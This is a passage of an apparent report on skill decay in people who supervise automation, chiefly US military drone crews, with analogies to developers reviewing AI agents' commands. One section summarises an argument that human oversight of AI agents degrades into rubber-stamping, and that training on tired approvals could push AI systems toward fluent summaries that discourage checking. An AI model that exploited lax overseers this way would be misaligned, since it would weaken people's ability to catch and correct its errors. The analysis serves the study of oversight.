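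*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, defines deskilling as the degradation of competencies that people had already acquired. This definition doesn't cover a trainee who has always worked with AI and never acquired them. She may be just as helpless as a deskilled specialist when the AI fails, but she needs a different remedy. Someone who has lost a skill usually relearns it quickly, so a short refresher may be enough, whereas someone who never had it needs the initial training. Bainbridge worried that the second generation of operators in an automated plant would never have learned the skills.

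There is little evidence on this in medicine yet. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that beginners detect more adenomas while the AI is on. It identifies how well they perform without AI after training as the priority for future research. In a letter printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, two Israeli gastroenterologists warn that trainees who look for the AI's markers may never learn to search the bowel wall systematically.

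Most of the controlled experiments on unaided performance after AI use are about this kind of learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, but only some people had a chatbot, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

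That gap is probably an overestimate, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying. The second experiment tested everyone before the chatbot was available. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant, with chatbot users solving 71% of the test problems and the others 77%. The 61% of chatbot users who said they mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without the chatbot. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison does not show that asking for hints prevents lower scores.

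These sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, far too short for skills to decay. The people without a chatbot had practised on 11 fraction problems, while many of those with one had copied its answers. The chatbot group also became slightly more likely to skip a problem, although that difference was clear only in the first of the two fraction experiments. The lesson for supervisors is about missed practice, because completing a task with AI may do much less for a person's skill than completing it alone.

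Other research supports this, with exceptions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking an AI for help. People asked more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Their scores with the AI also overstated how well they could solve the puzzles alone. These results were linked mainly to how much help people chose to take, so they may partly reflect the kind of people who ask for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI gained less mastery of an unfamiliar code library. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill, and cautions that results like these do not establish durable skill loss.

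Some people seem to practise with AI and still improve. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) searched competitive programmers' records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt with little debugging. Programmers with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had been on the rosters of elite contests. Yao's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The records cannot prove this, since nobody observed the programmers using AI, but they are consistent with the idea that the same tool can provide practice or reduce it, depending on how people use it.

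### Does overseeing an AI make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no new data, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the claim that people cannot reliably catch an AI agent's errors by checking its finished output, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. In their account, this takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, but the agent has taken over the work that exercises these abilities. The supervisor is left to approve a stream of mostly harmless requests and eventually stops reading them closely. Beginners may never develop the expertise.

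They add that the damage may feed back into the AI. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads fluently, the system may start producing confident, simplified summaries that make careful checking even less likely. They don't claim that anyone has observed this loop.

The cited evidence is uneven. Much of it concerns people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and some consists of developers' own accounts of boredom and fading attention. The most relevant source is a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. They assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study shows that these developers took shortcuts, but not that they used to check more carefully.

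The paper considers the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, at least for a narrow perceptual skill. In the NASA experiment, too, pilots who kept their minds on the flight did better than those whose attention drifted. If following the automation closely is itself practice, perhaps only passive oversight is harmful. For example, a developer who predicts what a command will do before reading the agent's explanation is practising her judgement in a way that she would not by clicking "approve" fifty times.

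### Which old skills intervention still requires

People have long given up skills that machines made unnecessary, and Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this can be reasonable in colonoscopy too. They call the change skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame may spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

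A supervisor can safely let a skill go if she would not need it during a failure, or if something else would reliably take its place. For example, a developer supervising an agent can forget the exact spelling of commands, because she can look them up while the agent waits. But checking a machine requires some knowledge that does not come from the machine, so she still needs to be able to tell live customer records from test data herself. The agent may confuse the two, and its explanation will then contain the same confusion.

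The need for hand control depends more on the equipment. A pilot needs it if the autopilot can disconnect and leave her flying manually, even once in ten years, but not if her drone accepts only typed commands for altitude and heading. The NASA results suggest that well-learned hand-flying skills last fairly well, but that is no reason to stop practising them. In its reply to the letters, the Polish team cited research in which heavy automation had weakened airline pilots' manual skills. A new pilot who has never flown much by hand would not have well-learned skills to rely on.

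An airline could reasonably drop radio-beacon navigation from pilot training if its aircraft carried an independent backup and controllers could guide a crew that lost both the main navigation system and the backup. Its pilots would still need to know roughly where they were, what should happen next and which instruments to distrust. Otherwise, they could not tell when either system was wrong.

Close oversight of AI systems would become unnecessary if the systems were aligned well enough with what their users want. Some people expect this to happen, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. If it did happen, supervisors' skills could fall out of use, as long division has. Until then, an organisation that keeps a supervisor because the system might fail must still require that person to know how to recognise a failure.

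## How other duties and operations take the training hours

Even a short refresher takes working hours, and other work usually takes priority. Some of that work is operations, the supervisor's main job, such as flying missions or reviewing an AI agent's actions. The rest is additional duties unrelated to the system, such as guarding a gate. In GAO's 2015 audit of American drone crews, Army crews reported losing training time to additional duties, while Air Force crews lost it to missions.

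### Training gets the leftover hours

A supervisor's time budget is a subtraction:

training time = working time − operations − additional duties − administration

Suppose our drone pilot works 50 hours a week (the numbers are invented). She spends 36 hours on missions, including briefings and handovers, 6 on guard duty and cleaning, and 4 on paperwork and medical checks, which leaves 4 for training. If her squadron takes on 10% more missions, she spends another 3.6 hours on them and has 24 minutes left for training, a 90% cut. An extra four-hour guard shift would instead take all of her training time.

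Training suffers this much because it takes up a small share of the week and has the lowest priority. A commander is waiting for the mission and the gate needs a guard tonight, but cancelling a drill does no visible harm today. At the average decay rates in Tatel's dissertation, missing one quarterly session would lower our pilot's accuracy by two or three points out of 100. Hardly anyone would notice that, so the squadron can easily skip the next session too.

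The developer who reviews an AI agent's commands also has limited working hours, and reviewing can take up all of them. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the agent sends her 50 requests a day and she spends three minutes on each, for a total of two and a half hours. If her company gives her three such agents, reviewing takes seven and a half hours, roughly a full working day, and leaves her no time to practise diagnosing faults. With a fourth agent, she can keep up only by working late or spending less time on each request.

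Operations also provide some practice, so the budget has to be worked out separately for each skill. Our pilot's 36 hours of missions give her no practice at handling engine failures unless an engine fails, and doubling those hours might not give her any either.

### Why a crew trains less often than its members could

Some drills need several people at once. Suppose a simulator session requires our pilot, her sensor operator, an instructor and a technician, and each of them is free for 80% of the planned sessions. If their absences are independent of each other, the chance that all four are free is

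0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

For example, if a training session needs all four members of a crew, and each is independently free for 80% of planned sessions, only about 40% of sessions can go ahead. If the instructor, who is one of the four, takes on other work and is free for only 40%, the figure drops to about 20%. The crew then trains half as often, even though the other three members are no busier than before.

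Crew members' absences are rarely independent, and the number of sessions a crew can hold depends on how much those absences overlap. For example, a crew of four might need everyone present to train, with other duties taking each member away for 20% of sessions. The crew could still hold 80% of its sessions if all four were always away on the same days, but only 20% if no two were ever away on the same day. The total number of hours lost is the same in both cases, so a count of hours spent on additional duties is a poor measure of how much crew training those duties prevented.

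### Army crews at home

In January 2015 the US Army's Chief of Staff ordered a review of training in drone units to find out whether training was a factor in accidents during combat operations. The reviewers counted the hours flown in fiscal year 2014 by 65 units that were not deployed. These units had the Shadow, the drone that most Army drone pilots fly. The Army rates a Shadow unit that flies fewer than 340 hours as untrained on one or more of its essential tasks. GAO reports that four of the 65 units reached that threshold and the other 61 flew an average of 150 training hours.

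Units on deployment flew far more. Of 13 such units, 11 flew more than 440 hours and the other two flew between 340 and 440. Crews evidently could fly a lot when someone needed their pictures. Most flew very little at home, even though they had no such missions there and should have been preparing for the next deployment.

GAO held eight discussion groups with Army drone pilots and grouped them by rank so that they could speak openly. Each group typically had six to nine people. Every group said that pilots could not complete their training in their units and that they spent a significant amount of time on additional duties such as lawn care, janitorial work and guard duty. One pilot reported that leaders had regularly given him work unrelated to training, and that he had flown 36 training hours in three years, half of the 72 he needed under the requirement of 24 hours a year.

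He was short by only 12 hours a year, so guard duty cannot have filled every hour in which he might have flown them. The crew example suggests that, more likely, one badly timed duty can prevent a whole training flight, because the flight requires an aircraft, permission to use the airspace and the rest of the crew at the same time. If so, even a modest amount of lawn mowing could make a pilot lose much more training time than the mowing takes.

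Five of the six Army units that answered GAO's questionnaire had difficulty completing their training. One said that Army drone units rarely had the time. Another blamed limited training equipment and resources. A third said that Army Forces Command, which prepares units to deploy, kept assigning it to train other units, so it could not train its own pilots. Four of the six said that the Army provided too little money for training in units. In a follow-up two years later, GAO also blamed inadequate facilities and a lack of airspace.

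According to figures GAO published in 2017, the Army filled more than 100% of its drone pilot posts every year from 2012 to 2015. Even a fully staffed unit can lack a crew to train if some of its people are assigned to other duties, such as cutting grass.

The flight hours and the pilots' accounts support each other, but neither shows how much training the additional duties displaced. GAO did not check the methods of the Army's review. Officials at each base helped choose the pilots for the discussion groups, and GAO warns that their opinions do not represent those of all drone pilots. People who signed up to fly may also be more likely to complain about mowing than about a shortage of airspace. Still, the same complaint from all eight groups is hard to dismiss, and the low flight hours do not depend on the pilots' opinions. The audit provides good evidence that additional duties were one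 cause of the missed training, but it does not establish that they were the main cause.

### How soldiers came to do civilian jobs

Army personnel told GAO that the drone pilots did this work under a practice called borrowed military personnel, in which soldiers do jobs that civilian employees or contractors used to do. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2015), a separate audit, describes how the practice expanded. Automatic cuts in March 2013 reduced the Department of Defense's budget by $37 billion for the rest of the fiscal year. Parts of the department had already frozen hiring and released temporary civilian staff in anticipation of the cuts. Commanders gave some of the civilian work to soldiers, who served as lifeguards, gym attendants and groundskeepers.

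In February 2013 the department's acting head of personnel told Congress that borrowing soldiers went against the department's own policy and hurt readiness, but that commanders would have no choice. Army rules normally limited such work to 90 days, with no extensions. The Secretary of the Army suspended that limit in March.

An Army official told the auditors that the effect on training appeared minimal. The Army's monthly reports showed an average of about 6,000 soldiers on "special duty" out of more than 500,000, or roughly 1%. That number is unreliable because it overstates how many soldiers were doing civilian jobs, by including those on military tasks such as funeral honours, and because none of the monthly reports covered every command that had borrowed soldiers. Fort Hood, a large base in Texas, reported 833 soldiers on special duty in February 2014 and 435 in May, largely because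 officials there had changed which soldiers they counted.

Even if the 1% figure is accurate, it does not show how individual units were affected, because it is an average over the whole Army. If every company of 100 soldiers lost one person, few companies would miss much training, but taking the same number of soldiers from small specialist units could stop some of those units from training for months. Army officials accepted that a low total did not rule out harm to individual units, and GAO cited the drone pilots as an example.

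Officials at all five installations that the auditors visited said that, as a precaution, they drew soldiers from units in the "reset" phase that follows a deployment, usually for no more than 90 days, and tried to share the burden fairly among as many units as possible. This probably protects units that are about to deploy, but it has two drawbacks for drone crews, neither of which the auditors examined. A crew in reset has just stopped flying real missions, so its skills will decay unless it trains. Spreading the work evenly can also break up more crews. If a base needs four people to guard a gate and takes one from each of four crews, none of the four can practise as a full crew. Taking one whole crew would leave the other three able to practise, though a fair rota would then have to give each crew its turn at the gate.

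Five years later, the armed services still saw little reason for concern. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2020), the Army, Navy and Air Force did not centrally track how many people they borrowed for other duties or assess the effect on readiness. Department officials said that any harm to training would show up in the ordinary reports on training. But harm to drone crews' training could be missed, because the Army had been merging their results with those of other units in its status reports.

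In the same audit, Navy officials said that sailors who volunteered for extra security work very rarely missed training, because they knew the security schedule in advance and could plan training around it. GAO gives no figures to support this. If the officials were right, additional duties do not have to displace training, and much of the missed training may be due to duties assigned at short notice.

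### The civilian job cuts of 2025

The conditions that led the Army to borrow soldiers in 2013 have partly returned. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that the Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, about 10% of the total. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Civilian staff shortages disrupt essential services at isolated bases, report finds* that hundreds of vacancies have since strained basic services at remote bases. Both articles cover GAO findings that the Pentagon had not assessed the effects of its cuts.

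A shortage of civilian staff does not prove that soldiers are doing the civilians' jobs, and it is even weaker evidence that supervisors are missing training. Alaska Public Media's *For months, federal workforce cuts made it hard for Ft. Greely* (2026) describes a missile-defence base with about 350 soldiers that lost civilian dining staff and had to cut its dining hall's hours for almost four months. Instead of having soldiers fill the jobs, the Army first gave them a food allowance, then hired a local vendor, and finally arranged for the state's labour department to recruit new staff. A spokesperson said that the base's readiness had not suffered at any point, although the Army had warned in contracting documents that the disruption could lead to mission failure.

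Fort Greely shows that an organisation can spend money on the problem instead of its supervisors' time. But it is only one base, and cooking for hundreds of people may be harder to hand to soldiers than mowing a lawn. It is unclear whether soldiers elsewhere have taken over civilian work since the cuts and missed training as a result. If the Army still has no central record of the soldiers it borrows, its leaders may find it hard to tell.

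### Air Force crews too busy to train

Air Force drone pilots spent virtually all of their flying hours on operations, whereas fighter pilots spent most of theirs training. Drone pilots averaged about 900 hours a year, compared with 500 for pilots of cargo and refuelling aircraft and 200 for fighter pilots, according to Air Force estimates that GAO published in 2017. Air Force officials cautioned that it is difficult to compare the workloads of different kinds of pilot, but the comparison is more informative about training. Officials at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told GAO that continuation training made up less than 2% of the hours their drone pilots flew. At that rate, a pilot who flew 900 hours a year would get less than 18 hours of training, while a typical fighter pilot would get more than 100. Time in simulators could change both figures.

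In December 2014 the general in charge of Air Combat Command, which most of the Air Force's drone pilots belonged to, wrote that drone units had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007. He attributed this to a continuous surge to meet the demands of commanders in the field. Units can reasonably postpone training during a surge because it is supposed to be temporary, but this one had lasted seven years.

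The following month, the Secretary of the Air Force said that drone pilots on average flew six days in a row and worked 13 to 14 hours a day. In March 2015 the Air Force had filled only 83% of the drone pilot posts it considered necessary for operations and training, and headquarters officials thought even the approved number of posts was too low. In all seven of GAO's discussion groups with Air Force drone pilots, pilots said they could not do continuation training because their units were short of people.

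The time budget shows why a shortage of 17% can be so damaging. If 83 people have to fly the missions planned for 100, each of them must fly about 20% more. Our imaginary pilot's 36 hours of missions would become 43. That would use up her 4 hours of training and add more than 3 hours to her week. (The 83% describes the whole career field, so individual squadrons may have been better or worse off.)

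GAO also examined 2014 training records from seven units at Creech. Pilots in these units had to train for seven kinds of mission, and they could count a real flight towards a training requirement if it included the necessary events. At least 91% of pilots completed the training for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (gathering information about an enemy), but only 26% completed it for air interdiction (diverting or destroying an enemy's military potential).

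These were the same pilots in the same units, so differences in diligence cannot explain the gap. Creech officials said that pilots regularly flew only one or two of their seven missions in actual operations, and met the training requirements for those by flying them. They had to find separate time to train for the other five or six, and often had none. Real missions were not ideal for practice even when they counted toward the requirements, because a crew watching a road for troops on the ground cannot break off to rehearse something else.

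GAO also states that on average 35% of the pilots completed the training for all seven missions. If both figures count the same pilots in the same way, this share cannot exceed the 26% who completed the training for air interdiction, which is one of the seven. The audit does not explain the discrepancy.

A footnote gives one possible explanation. The commander in charge of three of the seven units had excused their pilots from training for four of their missions that year. If the records counted those pilots as having completed everything he required of them, the figure for all seven missions would be too high. The exemption could also have lowered the figure for air interdiction, if that was one of the four missions. If nobody in the three excused units trained for it, and all seven units were of similar size, the other four would have averaged about 46%. Even then, fewer than half of the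 pilots who still had to train for air interdiction completed the training.

The commander gave the exemption because he was short of pilots and other resources, so it is also a case of operations displacing training. But he decided openly what to drop, and he may have judged that his pilots were unlikely to fly those missions soon. The records do not show whether he was right. They also come from one base in one year, and GAO warns against applying them to other units. Officials elsewhere, including at Air Force headquarters, also said that drone pilots rarely did continuation training. Some may have hoped for more pilots and had a reason to stress the problem, but the low completion rates make their accounts believable.

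### How a shortage of instructors feeds itself

Adding pilots would ease the pressure on training time, but new pilots need instructors. In March 2015 the training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where most active-duty pilots learned to fly the Predator or the Reaper, had only 63% of their planned staff. The general in charge of Air Combat Command told his superiors that the Air Force had not fully staffed the school because it was short of drone pilots everywhere, and that as a result "pilot production has been decimated". A headquarters official told GAO that the instructor shortage was a key reason for the pilot shortage.

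Together these two statements describe a loop. Squadrons have too few pilots for their missions, so the Air Force keeps experienced pilots on operations instead of sending them to teach. The school then turns out fewer graduates, so the squadrons stay short and their pilots keep spending training hours on missions. The next year, the squadrons are no better able to spare an instructor.

A shortage of instructors can turn a growing pilot force into a shrinking one. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a school should have 100 instructors, each of whom trains four new pilots a year, and that 300 pilots leave the service annually. With all its instructors, the school produces 400 pilots a year and the force grows by 100. With only 63, it produces 252 and the force shrinks by 48. As the force shrinks, each remaining pilot has more missions to fly and less time to train.

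In this example, moving one pilot from a squadron to the school eventually brings in four new pilots a year. But the squadron loses an experienced pilot immediately, while a new drone specialist needs about nine months of initial training, followed by mission training in the unit. A leader who has to fill tonight's shifts may find it very hard to give up a pilot, even if everyone agrees that the move would help within a year or two.

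The Army had added drone units so quickly that many of its pilots lacked the experience to teach, and it waived some entry requirements for its instructor course. One requirement for future instructors on the Gray Eagle, a larger Army drone, was 200 hours of flying. The pilot who flew 36 training hours in three years would need almost 17 years to reach that total at the same rate, unless a deployment added flying hours. A unit that cancels training may therefore lack qualified instructors several years later.

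By July 2016 the Air Force had filled 93% of its instructor posts, GAO reported in 2017, but it was not checking whether the extra staff gave pilots more time to train.

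## How training gaps are measured and what the measures miss

Leaders usually have to rely on records to judge whether supervisors are still proficient, and some records are much more informative than others. Suppose our drone pilot has been in her squadron for a year. The table lists six measures of her skill at handling an engine failure, from weakest to strongest, with invented figures.

| Measure | Her record | What it leaves out |
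|---|---|---|
| Course completion | Qualified a year ago | Everything since then |
| Hours | 900 hours flown this year | What she did in those hours |
| Count of events | Four engine-failure drills, as required | How well she did them |
| Currency | Last drill 80 days ago, within the 90-day limit | How well she did it and what she has forgotten since |
| Scored test | 84 out of 100, after a briefing and two practice runs | What she can do without preparation |
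| First-look test | 66 out of 100 on an unannounced first attempt | How she would do four hours into a quiet night flight |

Only the last entry gives any hint that she might mishandle a real engine failure.

### Course completion and hours

A record of course completion shows that someone met a standard, or at least attended, on a certain date. The record stays the same even if the person later loses skill. It can also leave out differences in experience that existed when people finished the course. Between October 2012 and February 2015, 186 Army drone pilots attended the course to become instructors. GAO found that the Army had waived at least one entry requirement, such as a minimum number of flying hours or a recent flight, for 73 of them. A list of qualified instructors would not show which ones had needed a waiver.

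Hours are a somewhat better measure because they fall when people stop training, and they are easy to count and compare between units. But an hour of routine flying counts as much as an hour of difficult practice, so a supervisor whose routine work increases can log more hours each year while her emergency skills decay.

### The Army's grades for Shadow units

For its 2015 review, the US Army used flight hours from fiscal year 2014 to grade the training proficiency of 80 Shadow units. The scale runs from T-1, the highest, to T-4. A grade of T-3 or T-4 means that a unit is untrained on at least one of its essential tasks.

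| Shadow units | T-1 (more than 440 hours) | T-2 (340 to 440 hours) | T-3 or T-4 (less than 340 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deployed (65) | 1 | 3 | 61 |
| Deployed (13) | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| At the Army's drone school (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 61 units in the lowest band averaged less than half the hours they needed to move up. Unless they trained extensively in simulators, they can hardly have practised everything they needed to, so their low grades are credible.

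The high grades are less convincing because they are based on total hours flown, with no breakdown by task. A T-1 should mean that a unit can perform its essential tasks. But two units that each fly 450 hours would both get a T-1, even if one divides the hours between all its tasks and the other spends 430 of them watching roads in good weather and 20 on everything else, including emergencies.

This is a reason to be cautious about the deployed units' hours. GAO describes them as training, but crews presumably spent many of them on real missions, repeating whatever tasks commanders needed. The Air Force's drone pilots at Creech likewise flew long hours but seldom practised most of their types of mission.

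A unit's total also doesn't show how its pilots share the hours. Suppose a unit of ten pilots flies 450 hours and, for simplicity, each hour is credited to one pilot. If four pilots fly 100 hours each, the other six would average about 8. The Army requires 24 per pilot each year, so more than half of the pilots in this T-1 unit would be well short.

The thresholds are crude. A unit that flies 339 hours is classed as untrained in at least one area, while two more hours would raise it a grade. The bands also do not distinguish a unit that flew just under 340 hours from one that never flew. A unit full of novices may need more than 440 hours to become proficient, whereas veterans may need fewer than 340.

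### Counts of events and currency

Counting training events shows which tasks a person has practised and how often. In 2014, the Air Force required drone pilots to complete a set number of training flights for each type of mission. A flight counted only if the pilot completed enough of the events for that type, and the squadron commander decided how many were enough. These counts showed GAO that most of the Creech pilots had completed their surveillance training but not their air interdiction training, a difference that total flying hours would not have shown.

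A count of completed drills doesn't measure how well they were done. If a pilot handles four simulated engine failures a little worse each time, her count still rises from one to four. Completion rates can also rise because someone has shortened the list of requirements, as may have happened at Creech.

The same thing can happen in an office. If a company counted the requests that its developer reviews for an AI agent, fifty a day would look like plenty of practice even if she had stopped reading them.

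A pilot who does four drills in one afternoon gets the same count as one who spreads them over the year, but may then go without practice for the rest of the year. Currency rules prevent this by limiting how long a pilot can go without a drill or flight. For example, Army pilots who wanted to become instructors on the Gray Eagle drone had to have flown a drone within the previous 60 days.

If a currency rule requires only that pilots have recently flown a drone, a pilot who flies four nights a week could satisfy it for her whole career without once practising an engine failure. A rule that specifically required the engine-failure drill would be much more useful.

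The limit may also be long. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, which reports NASA's experiment with Boeing 747 pilots, describes the American rules for pilots in general. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still legally fly by looking outside, provided there are no passengers. For flying on instruments, which takes more thought, the limit is six months. The paper connects this difference to early research showing that people need to practise cognitive skills more often than hand-eye skills.

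A currency limit can partly reflect how fast a skill decays. However, on Tatel's averages, people who go six months without practice keep only about half of the accuracy they gained in training. Experienced pilots probably keep more, but some will have lost a lot by the last day they count as current.

### Scored tests

A scored test is the first measure in the table that records how well someone performs. A great deal depends on how examiners score it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airline training in the United States, and the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) is its guidance on a voluntary training scheme of the same name. The guidance includes a sample scale of five grades:

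- 5: performance stays well within the standard
- 4: the pilot makes minor deviations and corrects them in good time
- 3: the pilot recognises the deviations and corrects most of them
- 2: the pilot misses or fails to correct deviations, and is safe but has no margin left
- 1: the pilot makes major errors that could destroy the aircraft or kill someone

Grades 3 and 4 both meet expectations. If all 100 pilots at a small airline scored 4 last year and 3 this year, a pass-or-fail record would show everyone passing in both years, even though every pilot had become worse. The FAA requires airlines in the scheme to grade individual items on a scale with more levels than pass or fail, but the overall result of an evaluation is still pass or fail.

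Measuring deviations can reveal even finer differences in proficiency. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), researchers had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand using only basic instruments, and scored how far each strayed from the correct path. They had divided the pilots into four groups by rank and by whether they flew short or long routes, because these affect how much practice and training a pilot gets. The groups' average scores differed significantly. Currency records could not have revealed this difference, because all the pilots were working for airlines and had presumably met their currency requirements.

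The main weakness of an ordinary scored test is that people prepare for it, as our pilot did with her briefing and practice runs. Even under the FAA's scheme, qualified pilots may receive training and repeat a manoeuvre without penalty during the regular simulator session in which they demonstrate their manoeuvres. The final grade is a sensible measure of whether the session worked. But people relearn quickly, so the grade can stay high for years while the skill pilots bring to each session declines.

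### First-look tests at airlines

First-look testing avoids this by grading pilots before the session can improve their performance. The FAA's regulations, *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024), define a first look as an assessment of designated flight tasks before any briefing, training or practice on them in that session. It is meant to detect trends of declining proficiency due partly to the time between sessions.

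The Advanced Qualification Program grew out of a joint government and industry task force that met in 1987. In 1988 the task force recommended that the FAA approve training programmes for their content rather than for a set number of hours, and the FAA published the first rules in 1990. An airline in the program lists the manoeuvres in which pilots are likely to lose proficiency through infrequent practice, and the FAA approves the list. When a crew comes in for training, the instructor introduces one of these manoeuvres without a briefing and grades the first attempt.

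Pilots who get a poor grade on the first look do not fail, but they must practise the manoeuvre until they are proficient before their main evaluation. The FAA describes the first look more as a measure of how well an airline's crews as a whole retain their skills than as a test of individuals, so the airline combines the grades and looks for trends.

Suppose an airline tests its crews on an engine failure at take-off as a first look, before training, three years in a row. Their average grade falls from 4.1 to 3.8 to 3.4, but after training it is 4.5 every year. If the airline recorded only the grades after training, it would conclude that nothing was wrong. The first-look grades show that crews are arriving with less skill each year, perhaps because the interval between sessions is too long or because they use the skill less than they used to.

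The results can affect how often pilots train. An airline in the scheme must at first cover everything in a cycle of no more than 24 months, divided into two evaluation periods. It may ask to extend the cycle to up to 36 months, but must show that its people keep their knowledge and skills under the existing schedule. First-look testing is compulsory if the evaluation period is longer than the interval in a traditional programme.

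First looks can also test whether daily work maintains a skill. Airlines in the scheme classify each task by how critical it is and whether pilots perform it often enough on ordinary flights to stay proficient. If pilots do perform a task often enough, the airline need only test a sample of them on it. Grading some of these tasks as first looks can show whether ordinary flights provide enough practice, which an organisation that relies on hours never checks.

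*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), a study by an airline captain, used first-look data from 30 American airline pilots. The pilots flew five manoeuvres in a simulator using only the basic instruments: a take-off, an engine failure during take-off, a holding pattern, a landing approach and an aborted landing. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate, the highest grade of American pilot's licence. The average was below 4 on all five, ranging from less than 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs.

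In a survey, 53% of the pilots strongly agreed that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and an aborted landing on basic instruments alone. The other 47% somewhat agreed. Most also admitted that their basic skills had declined over time. But their answers about what they could fly did not correlate with their grades, so asking them would have been a poor way to find out who needed practice.

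Gillen's conclusion that skills decline without use is probably right, but his study had no earlier first-look grades for comparison. The pilots must have met the standard to get their certificates, presumably after preparing for the test. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect a lack of preparation, and might have existed from the start. In a real emergency the cause of the shortfall hardly matters, because the pilot will be unprepared then too.

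Gillen also found no significant difference between pilots of large jets and pilots of smaller ones, who take off and land far more often. This seems at odds with the differences between groups in *Flying the Needles*. A study with thirty pilots and a five-point scale could easily miss a moderate difference, so I would not conclude from Gillen's results that frequent landings make no difference.

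First-look tests also have limits. The FAA lets crews warm up in the simulator on other manoeuvres first, which probably raises the grades a little. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, unlike a supervisor during a dull shift. The FAA allows airlines to send examiners onto ordinary flights without notice, which removes the warning, but those flights seldom include an emergency. It may be easier to test supervisors of software with an unexpected fault. A company could put a harmful-looking but disabled command in the developer's queue on an ordinary afternoon and record whether she approved it.

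### How a gap disappears from reports

The US Army assigned each drone pilot a readiness level, which was more informative than flight hours, but the leaders who chose units for deployment did not receive these levels. Pilots at level three were developing their individual proficiency. They then progressed to proficiency as a crew at level two and as a unit at level one.

Army Forces Command identifies the units that are ready to deploy. Its officials told GAO that they needed to know the pilots' readiness levels to do this, but the unit status reports they relied on left out those levels because the Army did not require units to report them.

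Shadow units also belonged to larger units, alongside others with different jobs, such as intelligence. The status reports combined the training information for all of them and gave no details of the smaller units. To see what this can do, imagine a larger unit with ten subunits of equal size. Nine are fully trained, and the tenth, which flies the drones, is wholly untrained. The average is

(9 × 100% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%

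A unit can average 90% trained and have no crew that can safely fly a drone. A leader who sees that average will probably think the unit is nearly ready, which would be more or less true if every subunit were 90% trained. Weighting the average by the number of people can make it more misleading, because drone units are small. If the 20 people who fly drones are untrained and the other 480 people in the unit are fully trained, the weighted average is 96%.

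Forces Command officials said they had used the reports to declare units available for deployment, and later learned that a significant portion of the pilots had not completed their readiness-level training. GAO does not say how many units were involved or whether any of them deployed in that condition.

Reporting through a larger unit can preserve detail. According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Readiness Reporting*, a notice about equipment, the parent unit reports on its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones by uploading a monthly file from an electronic aircraft notebook. The Army could presumably collect pilots' readiness levels in a similar way.

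GAO recommended in 2015 that status reports include those levels, and the Department of Defense agreed. In March 2016 GAO told a Senate subcommittee that the Army had taken some steps but it was too early to know their effect. Army officials said in 2018 that they planned to revise the reporting regulation because drone readiness "was not previously captured". The old version, the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), was due to remain in force until September 2022. Its replacement, the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022), is dated 16 August 2022, more than seven years after the audit.

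GAO eventually closed the recommendation for a different reason. In November 2023 it received documents showing that Army organisations had held a monthly video conference since May 2016 to update senior leaders on the readiness of aviation units, including drone units. Forces Command staff had to discuss the drone units' flight-hour programmes at these meetings, and GAO decided that this met the intent of its recommendation.

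The meetings are probably an improvement, since drone units' figures are no longer averaged into a larger unit's and a general can ask what their pilots have practised. But staff must discuss flight hours, and a drone unit could report a full programme of hours month after month without anyone learning whether its pilots can handle an engine failure.

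## Why leaders overlook the gap

Merged status reports hid the state of drone crews' training from some leaders, but others had the figures and still let training slip. Some did not understand what the job required, and some thought the machine did most of it. Others had more requirements than time, so they reported whatever they could complete or excused people from the rest. Each cause needs a different remedy. A briefing may help a commander who knows nothing about drones, but not one who understands them and has no pilots to spare.

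### Infantry commanders in charge of drone crews

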